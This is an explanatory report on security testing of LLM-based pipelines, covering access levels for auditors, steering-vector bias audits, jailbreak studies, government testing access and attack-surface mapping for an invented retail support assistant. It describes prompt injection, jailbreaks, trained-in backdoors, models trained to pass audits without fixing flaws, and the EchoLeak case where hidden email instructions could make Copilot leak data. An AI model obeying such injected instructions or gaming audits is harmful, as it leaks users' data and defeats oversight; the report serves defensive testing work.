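# Inspecting the behaviour of AI systems to find security vulnerabilities

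## What it means to inspect an AI system for vulnerabilities

A security inspection of an AI system is an authorised search for ways to make the system break its own security rules. The systems discussed here contain a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to its input. Inspectors of ordinary software can usually read the code to work out why it behaved as it did. Nobody can fully do this for a large language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and researchers can explain only some of that behaviour. Testers still find security flaws in these systems, and companies pay outsiders to report them.

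Their success suggests that a tester who only partly understands a system can still tell where its flaws lie. Partial understanding here means knowledge that is incomplete but specific enough to say which part or input to test next. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on how one interprets it, which requires first deciding what counts as the system and what counts as a flaw.

### The pipeline and the path of one request

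The model is only one part of what a tester inspects. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats the whole deployed system as the thing to secure, including its monitoring and human operators. In this report, "pipeline" means that whole system, which includes the language model's instructions, the documents the system retrieves, the tools, filters and memory, and the code that joins them.

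*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application built on a large language model into three layers. The system shell is mostly conventional code, such as the interfaces, the modules that run tools, and the logic for retries and timeouts. The prompt orchestration layer assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The inference core contains the model, the settings that control how it picks its words, and its safety mechanisms.

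The example throughout is an invented customer-support assistant run by an online retailer. It can retrieve company documents, look up orders and send email. Suppose a logged-in customer asks whether they can still return a late parcel for a refund. The shell receives the message and records which account sent it. The orchestration code searches the company's documents for passages on late deliveries and returns, then assembles a prompt from the retailer's standing instructions, those passages, the earlier turns of the conversation, a list of the available tools and the customer's question.

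The model receives all of this as one run of text. It has no direct connection to the order database and can only produce text, in an agreed format, that names the order look-up tool and gives an order number. The shell recognises the format, runs the look-up and adds the result to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer text. This time it may draft an answer or request another tool, for instance to email the customer a returns label. A filter checks the draft before the customer sees it, and the memory component may store a note for the next conversation. A trace is the ordered record of such a run, including the documents fetched and the tools called.

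So one simple question has gone through the model at least twice and through ordinary code many more times. Conventional software tests still work on the ordinary code. Ma and colleagues find that behaviour becomes less predictable, and testing takes more resources, from the shell towards the model. They also point out that many faults arise where layers interact, as when a formatting error in the shell produces a malformed prompt, which leads to a strange output. If a bug in the support assistant stripped the "staff only" label from a retrieved passage, the model might quote that passage to a customer, and anyone who saw only the reply would probably blame the model.

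### Vulnerabilities, wrong answers and unwanted tendencies

If the assistant promises thirty days for returns when the policy allows fourteen, its answer is wrong and may cost the retailer money, but it breaks no security rule. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and its *Vulnerability* defines the term as conditions or behaviour that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This report closely follows that definition and treats a vulnerability as a weakness that lets someone make the system break a security rule, such as one about who may read a record or trigger an action.

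Part of the support assistant's security policy may be implicit. The retailer has presumably written down that customers may see only their own orders, but it may never have written a rule that the assistant should email order details only to the address on the account, because no one needed that rule before the assistant existed. It is still a security rule, and a tester who tests only against the written policy will miss violations of it.

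Unwanted tendencies of the model are harder to classify. Suppose the model tends to go along with any request that sounds confident. If the look-up code checks every order number against the customer's account, a request for a stranger's order returns nothing, even if the model passes it on. If the code accepts any number the model supplies, the same tendency exposes every customer's purchases. The vulnerability is therefore a property of the pipeline rather than of the model. The tendency fits rather well with one sense of *weakness* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model has permission to write to a database. A pipeline can also be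 vulnerable when the model works correctly, for example if a retrieval component with lax permissions gives a customer a restricted document.

Prompt injection, the best-known way to exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions, uses text to make a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or tool result that the pipeline fetches. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which usually means inducing a model to violate its safety policies. Attackers may use an injection for that purpose, but they may also use it to obtain private data or misuse a tool.

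Companies that pay for reports of flaws have had to draw these lines. Google opened a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, but Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct complaints about unsafe content to each product's feedback function, which records the context and model version that Google's safety teams need for retraining. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with apparent confidence, among the content issues that the programme does not cover. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are also out of scope, although attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data are in scope and earn the highest rewards. Google therefore probably pays according to what happened to the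 victim, and does not pay for steering the model alone.

OpenAI draws the boundary differently. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a safety programme for abuse risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities, while reports of access beyond a user's permissions still go to its older security programme. The safety programme accepts reports of prompt injection by a third party if the attacker's text hijacks the victim's agent at least half the time. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools.) That threshold is reasonable for a team sorting through reports, but it would be a poor way to define a vulnerability. An attacker who sends a thousand emails can expect about ten successes from a flaw that works once in a hundred attempts.

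Some practitioners would also count certain wrong answers as security problems. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, ranked misinformation seventh among the risks of language-model applications because a person, an automated workflow or an agent may act on it. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger. Either way, public incident records are a weak guide to where the flaws in a particular pipeline lie, so someone has to inspect the pipeline itself.

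The narrower definition has a practical advantage because the tester can name the rule and show that the system broke it.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box inspection

Three terms from software testing usually describe how much of a system a tester can see. NIST's glossary defines *black box testing* as examining what a program does "without peering into its internal structures or workings". *Gray box testing* assumes some knowledge of the internal structure, and *white box testing* assumes explicit and substantial knowledge of it. The glossary also calls these basic, focused and comprehensive testing, plainer names that AI researchers have not widely adopted.

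Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from the security and software-testing literature to the auditing of AI models. In black-box inspection, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot see what happens in between. In grey-box inspection, the tester can also see part of the model's internals. In white-box inspection, the tester has full access to the model's weights, which are its learned numbers, and to its internal computations.

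Researchers disagree about what a grey-box tester can see. For Casper and colleagues, it might be input embeddings (the numbers into which a model converts words), neuron activations (the intermediate values of its computation) or sampling probabilities (the scores from which it picks the next word). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" in nearly the same way. People who test agents use the term differently. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, take it from fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs to find any that expose a fault. A grey-box fuzzer adds light instrumentation to record what the program did with each input. For an agent, Zhang and colleagues record the sequence of tools it called and use that record to guide the search. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) also uses "greybox"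 for a framework that tests agents using traces of their tool calls.

Here "grey-box" covers both usages, but they are not interchangeable. Word probabilities can reveal that the model came close to a different reply, and they leave open whether any email went out. A trace shows that the email tool ran, and to which address, but not how near the model came to refusing. For the support assistant the differences look like this:

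| Inspection | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Messages to the assistant, its replies, and any email that reaches the tester's own inbox |
| Grey-box, from traces | All of that, plus the passages retrieved, the orders looked up and the address on each outgoing email |
| Grey-box, from scores or activations | The black-box view, plus the probabilities of the model's words or some of its intermediate values |
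| White-box | The model's weights and every step of its computation |

Real cases don't fit the table exactly. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* allows black-box access to include this text, although a tester who can read it knows more than one who sees only the reply. Access can also differ between parts of a system. The retailer's security team can read all the shell code but may reach the model only through an outside vendor's interface. The team is then doing white-box testing of the shell and something much closer to black-box testing of the model. By the definitions here, the whole inspection is grey-box, but a report that gave only that label would leave out most of what a reader needs to know.

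Access is also different from knowledge. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts attacks on predictive systems by what the attacker knows, so someone who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters mounts a grey-box attack, whether or not they can observe a run. Casper and colleagues keep a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, documentation, training data and similar background. A tester who has learned from the retailer's help page that the assistant can send email partly understands the system, though their access is still black-box. A colleague who has ten thousand traces but no time to read them understands less. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, but the central claim here is about understanding, and more access helps only to the extent that the tester learns from it.

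### Two forms of the claim

The claim that partial understanding is enough can mean two things. The weak version is that partial understanding narrows the search, so a tester who knows something specific about the pipeline finds flaws sooner, or finds more of them, than one who does not. The strong version is that partial understanding justifies confidence when the search finds nothing. People easily move from the weak version to the strong one, because a team that has just found several flaws by clever reasoning is likely to feel that it understands the system and to trust its own judgement when it stops finding them.

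Testing the weak form requires counting the flaws found by testers with and without the knowledge in question, working on the same systems with the same budget. Suppose a tester who can read traces needs 20 trial conversations to discover that the support assistant will email order details to the wrong person, and a tester without traces needs 200. That would be decent evidence for the weak form, at least for this kind of flaw. Accepting it wouldn't require any further explanation of the model's behaviour, because showing that the email went to the wrong address is enough to establish that the flaw is real.

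The same result would give no information about the flaws that both testers missed. The strong form needs an estimate of how many flaws were missed, and for that someone must know in advance what there is to find. The usual approach is to plant flaws and measure the detection rate, the share of them that the inspection finds. This estimate applies to a real system only if the planted flaws resemble the ones that occur there, and that resemblance has to be argued for. Mathematical proof cannot currently remove the need for such estimates. NIST notes that designers in modern cryptography can often prove security under stated conditions, but that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs and developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. The strength of an absence of findings as evidence therefore depends on the track record of the method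 that produced it.

Successfully narrowing the search can even count against the strong form. A tester with good reason to suspect the email tool will spend most of the budget on it and run fewer tests on document retrieval, the filter and the memory. The inspection finds the flaw quickly if the suspicion is right, but if it is wrong, the clean result mainly covers the part of the pipeline that was already sound.

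## Choosing how much access the inspection needs

Before testing starts, the tester and the system's owner have to agree on what the tester may see. That decision limits which parts of the pipeline the tester can inspect and how much confidence a clean result justifies. An outside firm hired to test the retailer's support assistant might get only a customer account, or it might also get traces, source code and help from the model's vendor. Each addition creates a burden for someone, so the firm needs a reason to ask for it.

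### The argument for looking inside

A language model accepts so many possible inputs that a black-box tester has to guess which ones are worth sending. Casper and colleagues argue that these guesses bias the result. The tester finds the kinds of failure they thought to look for and tends to miss those that ordinary test sets don't trigger. One example is a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

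Black-box access also hides which component did what. If the support assistant declines to give out a stranger's address, the tester cannot tell whether the model refused or the filter caught a draft that contained the address. The difference matters if the retailer later replaces the filter. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, because language models' explanations often do not match the computation behind their answers. Casper and colleagues add that an input that causes a failure gives the developer little guidance on how to fix it. The obvious remedy, training the model on that example, may not fix the underlying cause.

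Casper and colleagues' most important point is that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but not that none does. They think access to a model's internals could supply some of the missing evidence. In their example, an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only hold conversations and look for pandering, but white-box access lets them try to train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's internal values. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, however the user phrases the question. This is stronger evidence than many harmless conversations, but it assumes that the classifier would have found the information if it were there, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are imperfect.

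Access to a model's internals also helps auditors search for failures. Gradients measure how a small change in the input would change the output, so auditors can use them to search for harmful inputs. Auditors can also alter the model's internal values directly, or train the model a little further to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back. Gradients help less with language models than with image models, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Casper and colleagues accept that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts written by hand. They still want both approaches, because automated white-box searches find strange inputs that a person would be very unlikely to write.

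Access to documents, code and data is separate from access to the model itself, and for a pipeline it may be more useful for the effort involved. Casper and colleagues list several uses for this "outside-the-box" access: past test results let auditors concentrate on what nobody has tested, details of the training method reveal shortcuts, and training data can expose harmful or tampered content. If a design document showed that the retailer added the email tool after its last security review, a tester would know where to begin without knowing anything about the model's weights.

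### The reply from practice

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their flaws, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not provide. An attack tuned to the model alone may also fail against the product built around it.

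The reverse mistake is to ignore the ordinary software. In one video-processing product, the team found a well-known kind of flaw in an outdated component, which studying the model would not have revealed. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend that testers try simple techniques first, on the whole system.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a partial understanding of the system to choose targets. They start from a harm that someone could suffer and work backwards through the paths that could lead to it, considering what the system can do and where people use it. For the support assistant, the tester might start from "a stranger receives a customer's order details" and list the parts that could allow this: the look-up code, the email tool, the memory and perhaps document retrieval. Knowing what a model can't do also saves effort. They note that a small model may be unable to read text in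 certain encodings, so testing it with encoded instructions would probably waste time.

This evidence is useful, but it is a report of experience, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not count the flaws that each technique found. Nor can they count the flaws that every technique missed. The team also works for the company that makes the products, so it can presumably get answers about a design that an outsider with the same black-box access could not. They concede that they have little insight into why a prompt produces harmful content or which other prompts would do the same, which is close to Casper and colleagues' complaint. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Microsoft's experience concerns the weak form of the claim, while Casper and colleagues mainly address the strong form.

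### An internal test that found what input-output tests missed

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) compared the two kinds of access directly in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, although they looked for bias rather than security flaws. They gave models with seven or eight billion parameters four simulated tasks: judging defendants, scoring credit applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions.

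Their black-box test changed the person's stated gender, or a cue to race such as dialect or a first name, and measured how far the average outcome moved. The internal test removed any explicit statement of gender or race from the text and changed the concept inside the model. To do this for gender, the researchers used separate texts to find a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal values that runs from masculine to feminine. They then adjusted the model's internal state for each applicant:

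h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here h is the set of internal values at one layer of the model, v is the steering vector, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. The number ρ measures how far h already lies along that direction from a neutral point, so subtracting ρv̂ removes the gender signal the model picked up from the text. The researchers then added a controlled amount, λ, which ran from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. They fitted a straight line to the model's outputs across these values and used its slope as the sensitivity score. A model that ignores gender should have a slope close to zero.

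The credit task used 1,000 applicant profiles. The figures in the table below are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model was more inclined to rate men as bad risks.

| Model | Stated gender (black-box) | Strongly gendered names (black-box) | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
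| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

An auditor who only switched the stated gender would have found a difference of less than one point in Llama-3.1 and passed it, while steering gave a score of about five. The gap was wider in the courtroom task. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, convicted speakers of African American and mainstream white English at rates less than 3 points apart, but its steering score for race was almost 20. For most models in the admissions and medical tasks, both methods found differences of under one point, which suggests that steering does not indicate bias everywhere.

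The black-box figure is a difference between two groups, whereas the steering figure is a change per unit of λ, so a ratio between them means little. Cyberey and colleagues also repeated the steering test with a second vector, computed from different texts. The direction of the bias held in nearly every case, but Saul-7B's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62, so the two scores should be reported together. They attribute the drop to the two vectors coming from different layers of the model and having different scales. The black-box test was even less stable. When the researchers stated the speaker's race outright, Saul-7B's result went from 2.91 to −14.70, reversing direction.

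The researchers also checked whether steering disturbed the rest of the model's reasoning. They estimated how much of the variation in credit decisions came from each legitimate factor, such as credit history, before and after steering. Steering changed these shares by no more than 0.01, while adding names to the profiles changed them by up to 0.07.

The names in the table come from the most revealing check, in which Cyberey and colleagues replaced the applicants' stated gender, which they suspected was too weak a cue, with first names from US birth records. Llama-3.1's bias reached 4.26 points with names that belong almost exclusively to one sex, but fell to 1.26 when slightly less one-sided names were included. A black-box test could therefore recover most of what steering had indicated, provided the tester chose the right names. The original black-box audit failed partly because of its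 limited access and partly because it was a poor test. The internal result gave the researchers a reason to write a better one, which supports the weak form of the claim, since partial knowledge of the model's internals helped them choose the next input to try.

The retailer could use the same method to test whether how readily the model calls the email tool depends on how confident a customer sounds. It would have to check the ordinary code to find out whether that tendency is a vulnerability.

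### Why open and closed models make a poor comparison

Comparing open models, whose weights are public, with closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a vendor's interface, may not show how much access helps testers. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same 16 jailbreaks on six closed models and five open ones for *SoK*, a survey of prompt security that they have since updated. The jailbreaks succeeded 26.5% of the time on the closed models and 36.8% on the open ones. This difference does not by itself show that secrecy protects a model, or that testers find more when they can see inside.

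The figures support neither conclusion. All 16 methods worked through inputs and outputs alone, so none of them used the open models' weights. Hong and colleagues point out that the groups also differ in scale, safety training and serving policy. The researchers counted DeepSeek-V3 as closed, although its weights are public, only because they reached it through an interface. It had the highest average of all eleven models, at 49.2%, while GPT-5.2, in the same group, averaged 4.7%.

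Most of the apparent effect of openness on the totals reflects how the models behaved before any jailbreak and how well they could follow complicated instructions. Before any jailbreak, the closed models gave harmful answers to 10.3% of the test requests and the open models to 36.0%. The jailbreaks then turned safe answers into harmful ones at almost the same rate, 20.4% for closed models and 21.2% for open ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They also stopped some requests from drawing harmful answers, in 20.3% of cases on the open models but only 4.2% on the closed ones, sometimes because the model could not understand the rewritten request.

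Hong and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison, because they ran both kinds of attack on the same five open models. The four attacks that need a model's internals produced new harmful answers in 22.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for the 16 that don't. They also took about 59 logged queries per request, compared with one to four for the others. On average, access to internals helped very little, which fits Microsoft's experience better than Casper and colleagues' expectations. However, four methods are a small sample, and the averages don't show whether they found failures that the other 16 would have missed. AuditBench, a set of models with planted flaws, allows a more direct test of this.

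### What the government institutes received

The most detailed public accounts of outside access date from September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and the UK AI Security Institute.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI and AISI received safeguard prototypes before release, models in several configurations from unprotected to fully protected, and documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. They could also see scores from the classifiers that screen conversations for misuse. Anthropic says the documents helped testers focus on valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

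OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving each institute different access. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used it to learn the system's architecture before testing the released version. UK AISI received safeguard prototypes, model variants without some of the usual guardrails, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so the testers could examine parts of the system separately, which addresses one of the limits Casper and colleagues describe. The institutes found flaws in both companies' systems, and the companies report using the findings to make repairs and strengthen their safeguards.

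The testers' own statements are shorter. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute says its evaluations benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI helped identify security issues but leaves the details to the companies' posts.

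All of this evidence comes from participants who had reason to be pleased with the result, and nobody reports running the same tests without the extra access. OpenAI also concedes that real attackers would lack these resources and would find some of the failures much harder to reach. Deeper access may therefore help inspectors find more flaws per week of work but make it harder to judge which matter most. Neither company includes model weights in its list. Both describe grey-box access with plenty of documents and special configurations, which falls short of the white-box audits that Casper and colleagues recommend.

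In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms. Under the new agreements, CAISI can assess models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

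The UK institute's access became less certain. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. When developers grant access voluntarily, an external tester can lose it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its testing.

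Outsiders also find it hard to learn what the US testers can now see. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US centre, now renamed and abbreviated as CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods, a point that applies equally to government and private audits.

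### What access costs

Developers worry most about leaks, which could expose trade secrets and, if someone misused a stolen model or training method, harm the public. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors send their analyses to the developer's servers and the weights never leave. Auditors could first prepare the analyses on a mock model. For more flexible work, they could visit the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already work under, would add further protection.

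These safeguards could reduce the risk to roughly the level a company already accepts from its own employees. The remote option is still unfinished, however. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal values that look harmless may allow a recipient to reconstruct a model's weights, and they suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Organisations also have to protect what they prepare for the testers, because a model without safeguards is more dangerous to lose than the released version, and a list of known weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

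The retailer's confidentiality problem is that its traces contain customers' names, addresses and purchases, and an outside tester rarely needs any of them. Test accounts with invented orders would remove most of the risk at little cost.

The time that inspection takes is harder to reduce. OpenAI met the UK institute about once a week from May to August 2025 and built custom configurations for it, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with its testers during critical phases. Few retailers could ask that much of a model vendor. Government testing can also delay a release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that a US executive order set up voluntary federal vetting of up to 30 days before a model's public release. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, but objected to making such a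 process the long-term default.

Partly because of these costs, access tends to depend on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a company's own teams have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access, although they often see failures that controlled tests do not produce. This pattern is a poor guide to how much access a particular inspection needs.

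### Matching access to the question

A tester can make a better case for access by first writing down the questions, then requesting only the access needed to answer each one. Some questions require only a customer account, and a lot of work on agents, including VeriGrey, requires only a record of tool calls.

| Question about the support assistant | Least access that can answer it | Why the tester needs it, or what it leaves open |
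|---|---|---|
| Can one customer obtain another customer's order details? | Black-box, with two test accounts | One disclosure proves the flaw, but repeated refusals do not rule it out |
| Does the assistant email order details to an address that is not on the account? | Black-box if the tester owns the address, otherwise traces | The reply may state that an email went out when none did |
| Which document or tool result supplied a leaked detail? | Grey-box, from traces | The same reply could have several origins |
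| Did the model refuse, or did the filter block its draft? | Grey-box, with a record of the draft | The customer sees the same refusal either way |
| Does the look-up code check every order number against the account? | The shell's source code | Black-box tests cover only the order numbers tried |
| How close did the model come to calling the email tool when it did not call it? | Grey-box, from word probabilities | A trace records only the choice that the model made |
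| Does the model's internal representation of a customer's authority affect which tools it calls? | White-box, or an interface that lets the tester change internal values | Rewording messages tests only the wordings chosen |
| Did training leave a hidden behaviour that ordinary messages do not trigger? | White-box, preferably with the training data | Current methods may still miss it |

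## Mapping the pipeline before testing it

Once the tester and the owner have agreed on access, the tester maps the pipeline by listing its parts, what each part can read or do, and how information moves between them. The map gives only a partial understanding of the system, and the tester will miss whatever it leaves out. For example, a tester who doesn't know that the assistant can send email won't test the email tool.

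The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, puts mapping third in a sequence of eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The attack surface is every point where an outsider could reach or influence the system. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the July draft in more detail. During planning, the team sets the test's objectives and rules, and during reconnaissance it gathers facts about the system's design and defences. During mapping, the team arranges those facts into a map of entry points, data flows and safeguards, then marks known types of attack on it to decide what to test where.

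Attacks begin only in the fourth phase. The testers then check whether a successful attack could last beyond a single conversation, measure the damage and write up results that others can reproduce. In the last phase, the owner's staff repair the flaws and keep each successful attack as a test to rerun after later changes. A team will probably return to the map several times, for example when a reply contains a detail that none of the listed sources could have supplied, which means the map is missing a source.

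### What goes on the map

The most detailed instructions are in *AI security testing*, part of OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide that OWASP credits with shaping the international AI security standard ISO/IEC 27090. For a system that uses tools, *AI security testing* recommends listing the agents, the code that coordinates them, the tools, the data sources and every place where outside text enters, including user input, retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. The tester also marks the trust boundaries, where information passes between parties with different permissions. The support assistant has trust boundaries between any two customers, between customers and staff, and between the retailer and the outside world.

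Document retrieval needs a more detailed map because it makes copies. The pipeline collects documents from their sources, splits them into passages, converts the passages into numbers that a computer can search, and stores the result in an index. When a question arrives, a retriever picks passages from the index, and a second program may reorder them. A restriction on who may read a document can be lost at any of these steps. A copy may also remain in the index or a temporary store after staff delete or restrict the original. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore has testers record every source, each processing step and the rules that decide who may retrieve which passage. Returning a forbidden passage counts as a failure even if the model does not use it.

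For each rule, the tester should also note what enforces it. The shell's code might compare an order's account number with the customer's login, or the only control might be a standing instruction to the model not to discuss other people's orders. The two can look identical in a design document, but the OWASP AI Exchange warns that a control existing only in the model's instructions does not hold against prompt injection.

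The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) adds an inventory of the software, in which testers record whether each component is a commercial service, open-source software or the organisation's own work. They also collect the versions and permissions of plug-ins, the existing filters and the instructions given to the model. If the owner has a bill of materials, a list of the system's software components, it saves some of this work. The guide also allows for pipelines in which one language model writes search queries, another drafts the answer and a third inspects it, and each model needs its own entry.

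Testers decide where to start in a long inventory through threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system, what they would want and how they could get it. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises teams to identify the information that needs protection, develop scenarios in which it could be harmed, and then choose which access points to test. Microsoft's red team similarly works backwards from a harm. Both institutions offer professional advice rather than experimental results, but testers can hardly choose a sensible target without some version of this process.

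### EchoLeak and the connections between parts

A map that lists a pipeline's parts but not their connections would not have revealed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's email and work documents. The security company Aim Security found the flaw, which the public catalogue of software flaws lists as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies four elements: an email from an outsider, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, the model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a route for requests to leave the system. Together, they could have let an outsider obtain confidential information without the user clicking on anything.

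Most of these elements are useful by themselves. People need to receive email from strangers, and an assistant that can't read their documents is not much help. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the developer Simon Willison attributes the danger to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A tester who examined the mail system, the search function and the outgoing requests separately might have passed all three.

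Even if the model was at fault, Copilot could not have leaked data to an outsider if the pipeline had offered no route out. This is true of both errors that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) considers: Copilot may have failed to distinguish hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands and complied anyway.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft released a first fix in April, and new problems appeared in May, according to The Decoder. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried to block the routes through the affected applications, but this failed because the model behaved unpredictably and there were so many routes. Microsoft finally fixed the hosted service, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no known exploitation.

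The public statement about the fix mentions updated products and additional layers of defence but doesn't name the component that changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that investigators would need system documentation and change logs to judge whether the patch was adequate. Severity ratings also differ, with Microsoft scoring the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database giving it 7.5.

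### A map of the support assistant

The table below is a first map of the retailer's assistant, drawn from its design documents.

| Part | What it can read or do | Whose text enters here | What enforces the boundary | Test first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Passes messages to the model | Any logged-in customer | The login | |
| Document search | Returns passages from company documents | Staff | A "staff only" label on some passages | |
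| Order look-up | Reads any order in the database | Customers' delivery instructions and couriers' notes | Code that should compare the order with the customer's account | **Yes** |
| Email tool | Sends messages outside the company | The model supplies the text and the address | An instruction to use the address on the account | **Yes** |
| Memory | Carries notes into later conversations | Customers, through the model's notes | Unknown | **Yes, after the other two** |
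| Output filter | Blocks some replies | None | Covers chat replies, and possibly emails | |
| Vendor's model | Reads everything in the prompt | Everyone above | Nothing: all the text arrives together | |

The order look-up comes first because it can reach every customer's purchases and a single check in the code protects them. Testing that check takes two accounts and very little time. The email tool is next because it can send data out of the conversation and only an instruction to the model controls where the data goes. The look-up can also put a courier's note, which comes from outside the company, in the same prompt as a customer's order details while the email tool is available. Willison describes this combination, but nobody yet knows whether it leads to a flaw here.

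Memory is on the list because the tester can't tell from the design documents whether the system stores notes separately for each account. If it does, there may be little to find. The retailer's engineers might be able to answer this in five minutes, and the tester could then spend the time on document search.

This ranking is a judgement, so the unmarked rows could still contain the worst flaw. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to decide in advance what they will cover and to report anything they leave untested as a finding. If the budget runs out before anyone examines the filter, the owner should learn that from the results.

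### When the documents are missing

An outside tester may have no design documents, and sometimes the owner has none either, but ordinary use reveals a good deal. If the assistant quotes a delivery date, it has some access to orders, and if its returns label arrives by email, it can send email. NeuralTrust gives the example of inferring a model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests, which is useful background but would not reveal which tools the retailer has attached.

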